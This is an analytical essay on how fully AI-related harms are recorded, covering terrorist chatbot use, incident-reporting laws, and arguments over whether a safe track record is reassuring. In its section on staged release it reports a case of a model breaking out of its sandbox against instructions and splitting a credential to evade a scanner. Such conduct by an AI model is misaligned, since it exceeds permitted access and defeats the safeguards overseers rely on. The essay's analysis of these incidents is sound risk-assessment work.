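An attack can be reported at the time without any mention of AI's part in it. Trenches had stopped a motorcycle assault by Islamic State West Africa Province on a Nigerian base. The fighters asked a chatbot how to jump the trenches, and 18 died in training while eight mastered the jump. A second assault then got across. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) provisionally matches this to an attack on Kukawa on 25 November 2024. A Nigerian news report at the time described fighters crossing the trenches but did not mention AI. The database's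 record dates from 6 August 2026, more than 20 months after the Kukawa attack.

Juelich's evidence is strong on whether the group used AI and how it organised that use, because former members of rival factions gave similar accounts. It is much weaker on how much difference AI made. Her 27 interviewees were recalling events from a year or more earlier. She did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. The interviewees were chosen because they knew about the subject and were willing to talk, so their accounts cannot show what share of Boko Haram's attacks involved a chatbot. Google disputes the importance of the help. In *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, a spokesman told The New York Times that the company's experts had reviewed the work and found the responses too general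 to result in misuse.

The chatbots that the former members described are also old, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved. There is some reason to doubt that the improvement is enough. Juelich cites a report of 18 November 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

She also found that the group's use of AI "remains conventional" (quoted in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*). Some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but she did not find it using AI to make chemical or biological ones. So the study revealed a great deal of previously unknown chatbot misuse, but no near-catastrophe.

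Unrecorded harm from AI in this conflict could still change the death toll. ASIS cites an estimate that the conflict has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s, or roughly 2,000 a year. If AI had been responsible for 1 percent of the deaths in an average year (an invented share), that would be 20 people, more than a quarter of the 70 or so deaths in Tech Against Terrorism's worldwide tracker.

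### Two ways to estimate what is missing

When two organisations have compiled lists of the same kind of case, the overlap between the lists gives an estimate of the cases that neither found. Ecologists use this method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The formula is

total = (list A × list B) / overlap

In an invented example, list A has 30 attacks, list B has 12, and eight are on both. List A therefore includes two thirds of the attacks on list B. If it also includes two thirds of all attacks, the total is 45 (30 × 12 / 8). The two lists together contain 34 different attacks, so an estimated 11 are on neither list.

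The method assumes that:

- both lists use the same definition and cover the same places and dates
- their compilers have matched the cases correctly and made no false entries
- being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other
- on at least one of the lists, every case had the same chance of inclusion

The third assumption is the least realistic for AI incidents, because compilers read the same newspapers. Suppose there were another 60 attacks in which police never discovered that the attacker had used a chatbot. Neither list could include them, so the overlap would still be eight and the estimate would still be 45, although the true total would be 105. Here the formula estimates only the number of cases that a compiler could have found.

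With lists this small, a slight change in the overlap also changes the estimate a lot. An overlap of six would give an estimate of 60, and an overlap of ten would give 36. The invented lists are about the size of Tech Against Terrorism's and ICCT's, but the real lists cover different regions and define a case differently, so applying the formula to them would produce a meaningless number.

The second method corrects for reporting lag, the time between a harm and its public record. Recent years always look better than they were, because some of their cases have not come out yet. Insurers have the same problem with claims that customers have not yet filed. They use older years to work out what share of cases is normally public after a given time, and divide:

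corrected count = cases known so far / share normally public by now

The figures below are invented.

| Year of the harm | Cases known at the end of 2026 | Share normally public by then | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18 | 90% | 20 |
| 2025 | 21 | 70% | 30 |
| 2026 | 16 | 40% | 40 |

The known cases suggest that the problem eased in 2026, while the corrected figures show it growing by ten cases a year.

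The correction works only if the lag stays the same. If reporters have begun to ask about chatbots after every attack, 60 percent of the 2026 cases might already be public, and the corrected count would be 27, fewer than in 2025. Lags also vary widely. The public learned within two weeks that the Tumbler Ridge attacker had used ChatGPT. A shooting at Florida State University killed two people in April 2025, and the earliest of the four entries about it in the OECD's monitor, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Aided Florida State University Shooter* (2026), came a year later. Boko Haram's training sessions took about three years to become public. Generative AI has been in wide use for only four years, so nobody can know yet how many cases take five years to become public. The correction also can't account for cases that never do.

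### How bad can under-reporting get?

Researchers have measured under-reporting directly in medicine. Many countries ask doctors to report suspected side effects of drugs to a central register. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared such reports with the side effects researchers found through intensive searches. In the median study, doctors had not reported 94 percent of the side effects. Half of the studies gave figures between 82 and 98 percent. Even in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85 percent.

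The medical studies disagree too much to justify applying the 94 percent underreporting rate to AI and multiplying every count by 17. At a rate of 82 percent the multiplier would be less than six, and at 98 percent it would be 50.

The comparison with drug side effects is useful for some AI harms and misleading for others. A delusion that a chatbot has made worse is much like a side effect, because it resembles an illness the person might have had anyway and a busy doctor may not ask about the cause. Such delusions could be as under-reported as drug side effects, or more so, since doctors have no established register for them. A deadly attack in Canada or France is different, because the attack itself is recorded and detectives reconstruct the attacker's last months, though they may miss the chatbot's role.

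The medical studies also suggest a way to measure how much AI-related harm goes unrecorded. Investigators could take every attack of one kind in one country, search all the seized devices for chatbot conversations, and compare the cases they find with those in the public databases.

### Errors in the other direction

Databases can also make the harm look larger than it is. The OECD's monitor adds new articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. The Tumbler Ridge shooting has at least three entries. OECD's *OpenAI Detected Violent Intent in ChatGPT User Before Canadian Mass Shooting* (2026), dated 21 February, lists eight dead plus the attacker. OECD's *ChatGPT Misuse Linked to Canadian School Shooting* (2026), from four days later, lists nine dead. OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School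 Shooting* (2026), which followed a batch of lawsuits in September, lists eight. Adding up the entries would give three shootings and about 25 deaths.

The AI Incident Database avoids this by grouping all articles about one event under a single incident, so its 45 articles on Tumbler Ridge count as one incident. But adding up the people it lists as harmed would also need care, because its list for the motorcycle case includes the 18 ISWAP fighters who died while practising.

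Growing press attention can make the number of recorded cases rise even when the number of actual cases does not. If 40 attackers a year used chatbots, and the share of these cases that became public rose from 10 to 30 percent, the recorded number would rise from four to 12. Lawsuits and official inquiries also raise the recorded number, since they lead to new coverage of old events.

The hardest error to remove is counting cases in which a chatbot was merely present. As with suicides, some overlap will occur by chance. If half of a country's 18-year-olds use chatbots, so will about half of its 18-year-old attackers, even if chatbots have no effect on violence. In Van Rootselaar's case, press reports archived by the AI Incident Database say that she had also apparently built a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting, and posted about guns on Reddit. A chatbot that gives advice plays a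 larger part than one that was merely present, but the advice does not show that the attack depended on it.

These errors affect each kind of record differently, so they do not cancel out neatly. Double counting matters most for the OECD's large totals, and reading the entries can fix it. Missing cases are a bigger problem for the small, carefully checked lists of attacks. For suicides and delusions, there could be many hidden cases and also many coincidental ones.

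### Could a catastrophe go unrecorded?

Even though some harm goes unrecorded, it is implausible that generative AI has already killed thousands of people in an event that nobody noticed. Thousands of sudden deaths would fill hospitals and mortuaries, show up in national death statistics, and leave tens of thousands of relatives asking what happened. Governments sometimes hide the size of a disaster, but they rarely hide that it happened, and never for long in a country with a free press. The other kind of catastrophe, in which people permanently lose control of AI systems, could begin unnoticed, but people would find out when they tried to stop the systems and failed.

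AI's part in a catastrophe would be much easier to miss than the catastrophe itself. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where the virus came from. If a future epidemic began with someone who had used a chatbot to solve a laboratory problem, the only proof might be a conversation on a laptop that no investigator ever finds. AI's role in a war could also stay hidden, because an army that uses a model to help choose targets has little reason to say so.

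Nobody has traced a catastrophe to generative AI, which doesn't quite prove that it hasn't caused one. This matters little in practice, because few events since November 2022 have killed thousands of people, and many of those were earthquakes, floods or heat waves. A hidden contribution from generative AI could matter mainly in wars. The harms missing from the record are mostly small, which makes the number of small harms a weaker basis for judging how close a large one is.

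### What developers must now disclose

New laws address the third step, disclosure, by requiring developers to report certain incidents to officials. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition includes some cases of stolen models, loss of control and models deceiving their developers. It also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The reports are confidential, but the public will get anonymised yearly summaries from 2027.

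New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. It is also the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). An auditor could find incidents that a developer had failed to report.

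The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold for reporting. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay, and a single death can qualify, even if the model led to it only indirectly. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

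A shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge would probably fall outside California's definition, because a user with guns killed the eight people, but it could fall within the European one. Developers cannot report what they do not know, so all these laws will miss people who run open-weight models on their own computers. The laws will still reveal incidents that companies would once have kept to themselves, so official counts are likely to rise in 2027 even if the amount of harm stays the same.

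## Why might four years without a catastrophe be reassuring?

Generative AI has clearly not caused a catastrophe so far, but people who find this reassuring still need a reason to expect the same in the coming years. They have offered four: attackers mostly lack things a chatbot cannot supply, defenders adapt as a technology spreads, gradual release exposes faults while they are small, and severe harm has not grown in step with the huge growth in AI's use and abilities.

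### What stops an attacker

Someone who wants to kill thousands of people needs not only a plan but also materials, practical skill and enough time before the police notice. If such people seldom lack information, a machine that supplies it will seldom determine whether they succeed.

Biological weapons are the usual test case because a small group could in principle use one to kill a very large number of people. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes how the Soviet Union struggled to copy its own anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed the weapon, then sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make it until scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years. The whole effort took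 five years, even though the state had the full instructions and did not have to evade the police.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames gaps in tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people cannot put into words. Individuals have some of it without realising, and teams have some that is lost when they split up. Covert programmes find it harder to acquire because the way they organise to avoid detection hinders learning. She cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as evidence that even the threat of an inspection or police activity can make a programme stop work and move its equipment.

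Few people also have a motive to use biological weapons. Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* and concluded that biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. Nobody can aim or time an epidemic, so a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack works better for almost any real goal. AI makes those attacks easier too, so attackers still have reason to prefer them. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet the country's deadliest biological attack of modern times is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

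The argument can be written as a product, in which each factor is the chance of getting past one obstacle after clearing the earlier ones:

chance of success = information × materials × skill × avoiding capture

Suppose a determined attacker has a 0.9 chance of getting the necessary information and chances of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.3 of passing the three later steps. With these invented values, the attacker succeeds 0.27 percent of the time. Perfect information would raise the first chance to 1 and the overall chance of success to 0.30 percent. Removing an obstacle that people get past with probability p multiplies the overall chance by 1/p, so help raises it most at the step where most people fail.

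The record supports this argument only if it includes many people who wanted to do harm, had capable models, and either failed because they lacked something other than information or kept to familiar weapons. Some of the record seems to fit this description. Juelich found that Boko Haram kept to conventional attacks. Its fighters also still needed deadly practice to master the motorcycle jump. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, a May 2026 article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, found that AI makes some terrorist activities more efficient but found limited evidence that it significantly increases operational capability.

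But there would also have been no catastrophe if attackers had barely tried. Terrorist groups are often conservative about technology, as Subrahmanian points out, because a failed experiment can destroy them. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, David Wells (2025) looked for the causes of what he called a relatively slow adoption rate. That December, Fortune (2025) reported that militant groups lagged behind China, Russia and Iran and still saw the more sophisticated uses of AI as "aspirational". If attackers barely tried, the years up to 2025 hardly tested the other obstacles. Boko Haram gives the reassuring argument some support, because it adopted AI early and went on fighting in the old way, but it is a single insurgent army that already had guns, territory and trained men.

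I would expect most of the argument's critics to press a different point, though: models may ease several steps at once.

A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center warns that language models and open-source biological tools can substitute for knowledge that once took decades to acquire. Jasper Götting's team wrote a test of practical troubleshooting on which OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of expert virologists. He told Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit only because nobody can keep all the scattered facts in mind. In the invented example, raising skill from 0.05 to 0.2 would quadruple the attacker's chances.

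Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a chatbot still gives only written instructions, which do not teach hands-on skills, and that a novice cannot tell when they are wrong. In one laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant help, which supports her argument at least for those models.

People who can make a biological weapon today rarely want to, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries that AI could give the skill to people who do. Suppose one person in a million would use the skill to kill. Among 10,000 people who have it, the expected number of killers is 0.01, but that would rise to 100 if a model gave the skill to 100 million people. The good behaviour of trained biologists is therefore little reassurance if the skill becomes common.

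Nobody knows how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Two experts gave Olvera estimates that ranged from under a hundred to tens of thousands. There have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which Steph Batalis of Georgetown University considers too few to show whether knowledge is the real barrier.

The argument is weaker for hacking, because there are no materials to buy and an AI agent can do much of the work itself. It does not apply to loss of control, which needs no human attacker.

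### Defences improve while a technology spreads

In "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, making products from them, and deciding to adopt those products. Each happens at its own pace, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. That would give people time to write rules, change habits and repair weaknesses. For catastrophic risks, the essay recommends resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, over drastic controls on the technology.

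Slow adoption can be only part of the reassurance, because an attacker does not have to wait for a hospital or a bank to reorganise itself around AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges this. Its argument about misuse relies on the balance between offence and defence, and on society's ability to shift that balance.

The best precedent for people who find the record reassuring comes from computer security. For years, free programs such as fuzzers have automatically found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders had better access to the systems under test and gained more. The early internet went less smoothly. Worms did billions of dollars of damage, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, until better patching, safer browsers and rewards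 for reporting flaws restored the balance.

Calm alone is poor evidence of this kind of adaptation, because people may have had nothing to adapt to. If the argument is right, harm should rise each time a new ability appears, then fall as defenders respond. The rate at which new threats appear also matters. If a new means of attack appears every six months and defenders need 24 months to deal with each, about four are open at any time (24 / 6). If new ones appear every three months, the number rises to eight, even though defenders are working as fast as before.

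Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure and that adoption is outpacing safeguards. Their warning weakens the argument that slow adoption will leave time to guard against the risks. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that effects may arrive gradually "at first", but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

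Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept much of this. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they think the pace of AI's effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They see institutions as a source of stability but in need of serious reform, and resilience as the most neglected defence. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that keeping dangerous models out of circulation gains a few months at most, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, by contrast, helps whether or not the customer used AI.

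That is a good reason to build defences, but a weaker reason to feel safe already. According to Transformer, no one in the United States was required to carry out such checks in early 2026. On preparedness for catastrophic risks, Narayanan's slides on the project read "We have work to do but we're on track", but in their essay he and Kapoor call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming.

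People who cite "AI as Normal Technology" for comfort also tend to overlook that it forecasts the median outcome and gives no probabilities. A reader could agree with that forecast and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent.

### Releasing models in stages

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment is to release increasingly capable models and learn from each before releasing the next. The company's *Planning for AGI and beyond* recommends a gradual transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) so that society can work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low".

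The policy assumes that progress is continuous, so that experience with the current model helps people prepare for the next. If AGI instead arrived in one jump, according to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the only useful preparation would be to treat today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need.

This argument depends on developers having found many faults early, repaired them, and not met them again in a worse form, so a record with no faults would not support it.

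OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not caught. In one task, it was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark it was working on called for results on the public code site GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and posted them to GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces, rejoined them later, and told the user that this was to get round the scanner.

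OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions instead of each action separately. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

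This is evidence that staged release finds faults, but it also shows why one model's faults may be a poor guide to the next model's. Earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of the sandbox, so their good conduct gave no warning of what the new model would do. The replay tested the new safeguards on known kinds of misbehaviour, which is easier than catching a new kind. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but it could not take back the model's harmless method because other people had already copied it into their own entries.

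The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues more generally, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, that one model can differ from the last in a way so important that the old precautions stop working. He adds that anyone who waits for visible effects before responding to exponential growth will respond too late. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems".

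The best reply to this objection is that the lessons don't have to carry over if each step is small and access is limited, because people will find each new fault while they can still stop it. This works only if the first serious fault of each new kind is visible and survivable. The model that dodged the scanner met that condition, since its output described what it was doing. Releasing a model's weights openly fails the condition, because the developer can no longer pause or withdraw the model.

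OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 shows how easily people can draw the wrong lesson from a quiet outcome. In 2019 the company held back the language model for fear of misuse, and it now attributes that decision to the old belief that AI would advance in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, its former policy lead, publicly disputed this account, Fortune (2025) reported. He said OpenAI released GPT-2 step by step and shared lessons as it went, as iterative deployment requires. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that does not make the caution a mistake, any more than an uneventful drive makes wearing a seat belt a mistake. Mowshowitz fears that a company that remembers the episode as merely embarrassing will be less careful when it matters.

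### More use, but no matching rise in severe harm

The simplest of the four arguments comes from Rohit Krishnan's *The AI vibe shift*, written for Freethink after the release of GPT-5. By then, developers had trained models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level some people had treated as a danger threshold. Chinese companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek had released powerful models, many with very little safety training by the American standards of 2023. But the feared disasters, such as a worldwide wave of hacking, had not followed.

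A doctor who suspects a drug of causing a rash expects more rashes at higher doses. Similarly, if severe harm were proportional to the use of generative AI, ten times the use should bring ten times the harm. The record is therefore reassuring only if use and ability have risen steeply while severe harm has stayed roughly level, with reporting at least as good as before. The record of attacks that kill a hundred people or more fits this pattern, but lawsuits over suicides and delusions have multiplied, so the argument works only when limited to the most severe harms.

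Four years without a catastrophe is weakest as evidence against a danger that starts very low and rises steadily with use, because such a danger can go unseen for years. A problem that caused 50 deaths in the first year and grew tenfold would be impossible to miss. But suppose the chance of a catastrophe was 0.1 percent in the first year and has doubled every year since. The chance of getting through the first four years without one would have been 98.5 percent, and the chance of a catastrophe in the next four would be about 22 percent.

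For misuse, only hostile use counts as exposure. Krishnan's side can reply that hostile use has grown too, as the lists of chatbot-assisted plots suggest, and that the plots have stayed small. That reply is sound but incomplete, because the argument still depends on what keeps the plots small.

Krishnan argues that engineers make a technology safe as they build it, because nobody would drive a car that blew up every so often, and he suggests that AI should stay safe for the same reason. This commercial pressure protects customers from faults they can notice. It does much less to protect people who never chose the product and so cannot stop buying it, such as the victim of a deepfake or a patient in a hacked hospital.

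### Why a mechanism counts for more

In its simplest form, the argument from rising use relies only on the absence of disaster. The arguments about attackers, defenders and staged release each rely on a specific obstacle to disaster, and people can check whether that obstacle exists without waiting for a catastrophe. They can observe how novices perform in a laboratory, time how long hospitals take to repair a known flaw, or count the faults that limited release caught before outsiders encountered them.

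People who know what has prevented a catastrophe also know which changes should worry them. If the woman with the cheese has also found the mouse hole and blocked it, she has reason to expect no mice next winter, and she knows to worry if the plaster falls out. Similarly, someone who feels safe because few people have the necessary laboratory skills should worry when robots begin to do the pipetting, which Olvera herself lists among the changes that could make biological attacks easier.

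Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Four years without a catastrophe were likely even on some very pessimistic views of AI, so they are only weak evidence against those views. The five years at Stepnogorsk are more reassuring, because they are much more probable if written instructions are not enough than if they are. But that evidence is decades older than ChatGPT, and it would be just as reassuring if generative AI had come into wide use last week.

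These mechanisms protect against some dangers better than others. The evidence is strongest for scarce skill, which protects mainly against physical attacks. Adaptation has worked before in computer security, but much of the work needed to adapt to AI remains to be done. Only staged release directly addresses loss of control, and it depends on the model's faults appearing while people can still correct them.

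## When does a safe track record mislead?

The usual reply to the track-record argument is the story of a turkey that knows every day so far has been good but doesn't know why it has been safe. The story is more than a century old, and its two best-known tellers drew different lessons from it.

### The chicken and the turkey

In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Bertrand Russell (1912) describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell used the example to question every expectation that the future will be like the past. Animals and people come to expect what has happened many times before, but he wrote that people may be "in no better a position than the chicken" even when they expect the sun to rise tomorrow. Because this doubt applies to all predictions from past experience, it gives no particular reason to distrust AI's record.

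Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who writes about risk, made the bird a turkey in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. In a passage that Business Insider quotes, each meal strengthens the turkey's belief that people have its interests at heart, until the Wednesday before Thanksgiving, when it "will incur a revision of belief". In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) gave the turkey 1,000 days of meals and a statistical department whose confidence in human kindness grows every day and is highest just before day 1,001. In a footnote to the prologue of *The Black Swan*, *On the Plumage of Birds*, he explains that his subject is rare events so large that they matter more than everything that came before, which he distinguishes from the philosophers' problem of whether an exception is possible.

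The slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher, who knew the date in advance. For Taleb, whether an event is a surprise therefore depends on what the observer knows. His own example is the attacks of 11 September 2001, which surprised the victims but not the attackers.

The turkey is right that it has been fed every day, but wrong to treat the meals as evidence of affection. Someone who keeps a turkey as a pet feeds it every day, and so does a farmer who is fattening it, so each meal has a likelihood ratio of 1. By day 1,000 the turkey has learned little except that it was not due to be slaughtered on any of those days. It would have learned more from seeing the farmer's order book than from another thousand meals.

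In *Black Swans*, the economist Jeffrey Frankel (2011) describes a black swan as an event that seems virtually impossible to people who consider only a short period and a few places, but unremarkable to people whose data include other countries and centuries. A turkey with records from earlier Novembers would have expected the slaughter. Nobody has such records for AI, because no society has yet experienced the arrival of machines more capable than people.

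A safe record can mislead under at least five conditions, and each calls for a different check.

### The process changes

A friend of Taleb's borrowed money to buy a package of subprime loans, which are loans to people with poor credit. The sales pitch was that "30 years of history show that the trade is safe", and the friend could find no fault with the evidence. The history was accurate, but much of it came from a time when lenders were more careful. By the mid-2000s, many mortgage lenders no longer checked what borrowers earned, because they quickly sold the loans to someone else.

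People who compare AI to the turkey usually have this condition in mind, since developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones.

### Rare large losses dominate the total

Taleb also describes a portfolio that depended on British interest rates between 1988 and 2008. Close to 99 percent of the variation in its value came on one day, when the European Monetary System collapsed. A trader who studied all the other 5,000 or so working days would have concluded that the portfolio was stable.

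But some totals depend mostly on a few extreme cases, so ordinary cases contain very little information about them. Taleb estimates that adding Bill Gates to a group of 1,000 people multiplies the group's wealth more than 100,000 times, whereas adding the heaviest person on the planet barely changes its total weight. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb's technical book, therefore warns against comparing pandemics, where the extremes matter most, with drownings in swimming pools, where they do not.

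Some harms from AI affect each victim separately, while others could spread. Fraud has thousands of victims, but one scam does not cause the next. An engineered virus would spread from each victim to others, so a steady count of small attacks planned with chatbots is nearly useless for predicting an engineered epidemic. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), which Taleb co-wrote, limits its case for precaution to processes that multiply in this way and threaten a whole system, and it acknowledges that some claims of risk are frivolous.

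### Danger builds up unseen

An economy can become calmer and more fragile at the same time. In 2004 Ben Bernanke, who later headed the US central bank, described a "great moderation" in which the economy was becoming more stable. Taleb thinks hidden risks were accumulating in the banks throughout that period, and that Bernanke mistook low volatility for low risk. Similarly, if forest managers put out every small fire, dead wood accumulates until a fire starts that nobody can put out.

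Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, turn this pattern into an argument against some AI safety work. The paper's subtitle is *A Climb to Armageddon?*, and the three philosophers begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI runs:

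1. AI will certainly suffer a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.
5. Therefore people should not take those safety measures.

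The philosophers present this as a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilisation does not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

Optimists reply that safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. The last steps towards perfect safety are the hardest, while causing damage takes no precision. And even if AI's powers to protect and to harm were evenly matched on average, the power to harm would sometimes be greater, and the results would be worse the more powerful AI had become. They make similar objections to measures that soften the climber's fall instead of preventing it, but concede that fixing handles to the rock could be a great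 idea, because the climber could grab them on the way down.

The conclusion depends heavily on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one 100,000. If one or the other must happen, delaying it means 90,000 more deaths. But if the safety measures also cut the chance of any failure to 5 percent, the expected number of deaths falls to 5,000, fewer than the early failure would have caused. At 10 percent, the expected deaths would equal the early failure's 10,000. If the later failure would kill all eight billion people, however, the measures would have to cut the chance to about one in 800,000 to keep expected deaths at 10,000, which is why Cappelen and colleagues think only near-perfect safety would do.

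These calculations also rely on the assumption that an early failure would prevent the later one. A climber who breaks a leg goes home, but AI developers might carry on. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and a bystander can save only the village. Saving the village means that the first successful attack is larger, but it is still the right choice because the other two attacks will happen either way.

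Cappelen and colleagues answer that the later disasters may not be certain, and that destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself. That is possible, but it fits badly with their reply to the suggestion that society will learn from AI failures. There they argue that institutions may apply the lessons too slowly to keep up.

How useful an accident would be also depends on how humanity is supposed to survive. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that if survival depends on banning more powerful AI, people should use accidents to win support for a ban, but if it depends on overseeing powerful AI reliably, they should try very hard to prevent accidents.

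The premise that safety measures raise the height of the fall is false for at least one of them. A commenter on a forum page about the paper by Cappelen and colleagues points out that many people who fear AI want to pause its development. A pause would keep the climber at her current height.

People can also learn from small failures without letting them turn into disasters. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that safety-critical fields stay safe by preserving ways to report mistakes, challenge them and learn from them, including from near misses. An airline that investigates a near miss learns much of what a crash would have taught it, without the deaths. On this view, a clean record is dangerous when people have stopped noticing mistakes. Generative AI's record is not clean in that way, since developers have reported many faults, including the case of the model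 that disguised a credential to get it past a scanner. But some faults have taken months to become public, and nobody knows how many remain hidden.

### Someone has an interest in the good record

Taleb complains that banks pay bonuses for results over a few years, although the risks may take much longer to show. Suppose that each year a trading strategy has a 95 percent chance of earning $10 million and a 5 percent chance of losing $500 million. On average it loses $15.5 million a year. Yet an executive who runs it for five years has a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵) of leaving with five bonuses and a perfect record, without falsifying anything.

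A fraudster may pay early investors on time to attract more of them. The good record is then part of the fraud, so a longer one should not reassure anyone who suspects that motive.

AI companies have an interest in looking safe, and they hold much of the evidence. OpenAI, for example, tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge chat logs secret. This is a reason to seek evidence that the companies do not control, such as court records and outside tests. A model that behaved well only when watched would also make the record misleading, even if its developer were completely honest.

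### Nobody survived to record the disaster

An investor who studies only the funds that are still in business will find few disasters, because most funds that had one have closed. Suppose that 1,000 funds each have a 10 percent chance of collapse every year. After ten years about 349 remain, and each still has a 10 percent chance of collapsing the next year, even though it can truthfully advertise a decade without a collapse.

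*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies this idea to humanity. People can find traces only of past disasters that allowed people to exist afterwards. Nobody will ever find a crater from a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit Earth within the last million years, because the impact would have left nobody to look for it. The paper calls this range of undiscoverable disasters the anthropic shadow. It argues that the shadow leads people to underestimate the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars.

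In their simplest model, a disaster has a probability P of happening in some past period, and humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. The chance that the disaster happened, given that people are here to ask, is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The eruption of Toba in Indonesia some 74,000 years ago may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. If an eruption that large has a 50 percent chance of occurring and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it, half of all possible histories contain the eruption, but only 9 percent of those with survivors do. Survivors who took 9 percent as the true chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, so on this view a disaster-free past offers no reassurance about events that nobody could survive.

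The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), denies that the shadow produces a bias like the one in the fund records. The dispute depends on whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. A man survives 20 rounds of Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver that is either empty or holds one bullet, spinning the cylinder before each pull. He could never have observed his own death. But if he first thought the two possibilities equally likely, he should now be about 97 percent sure that the revolver is empty, because he would have survived a loaded one only 2.6 percent of the time.

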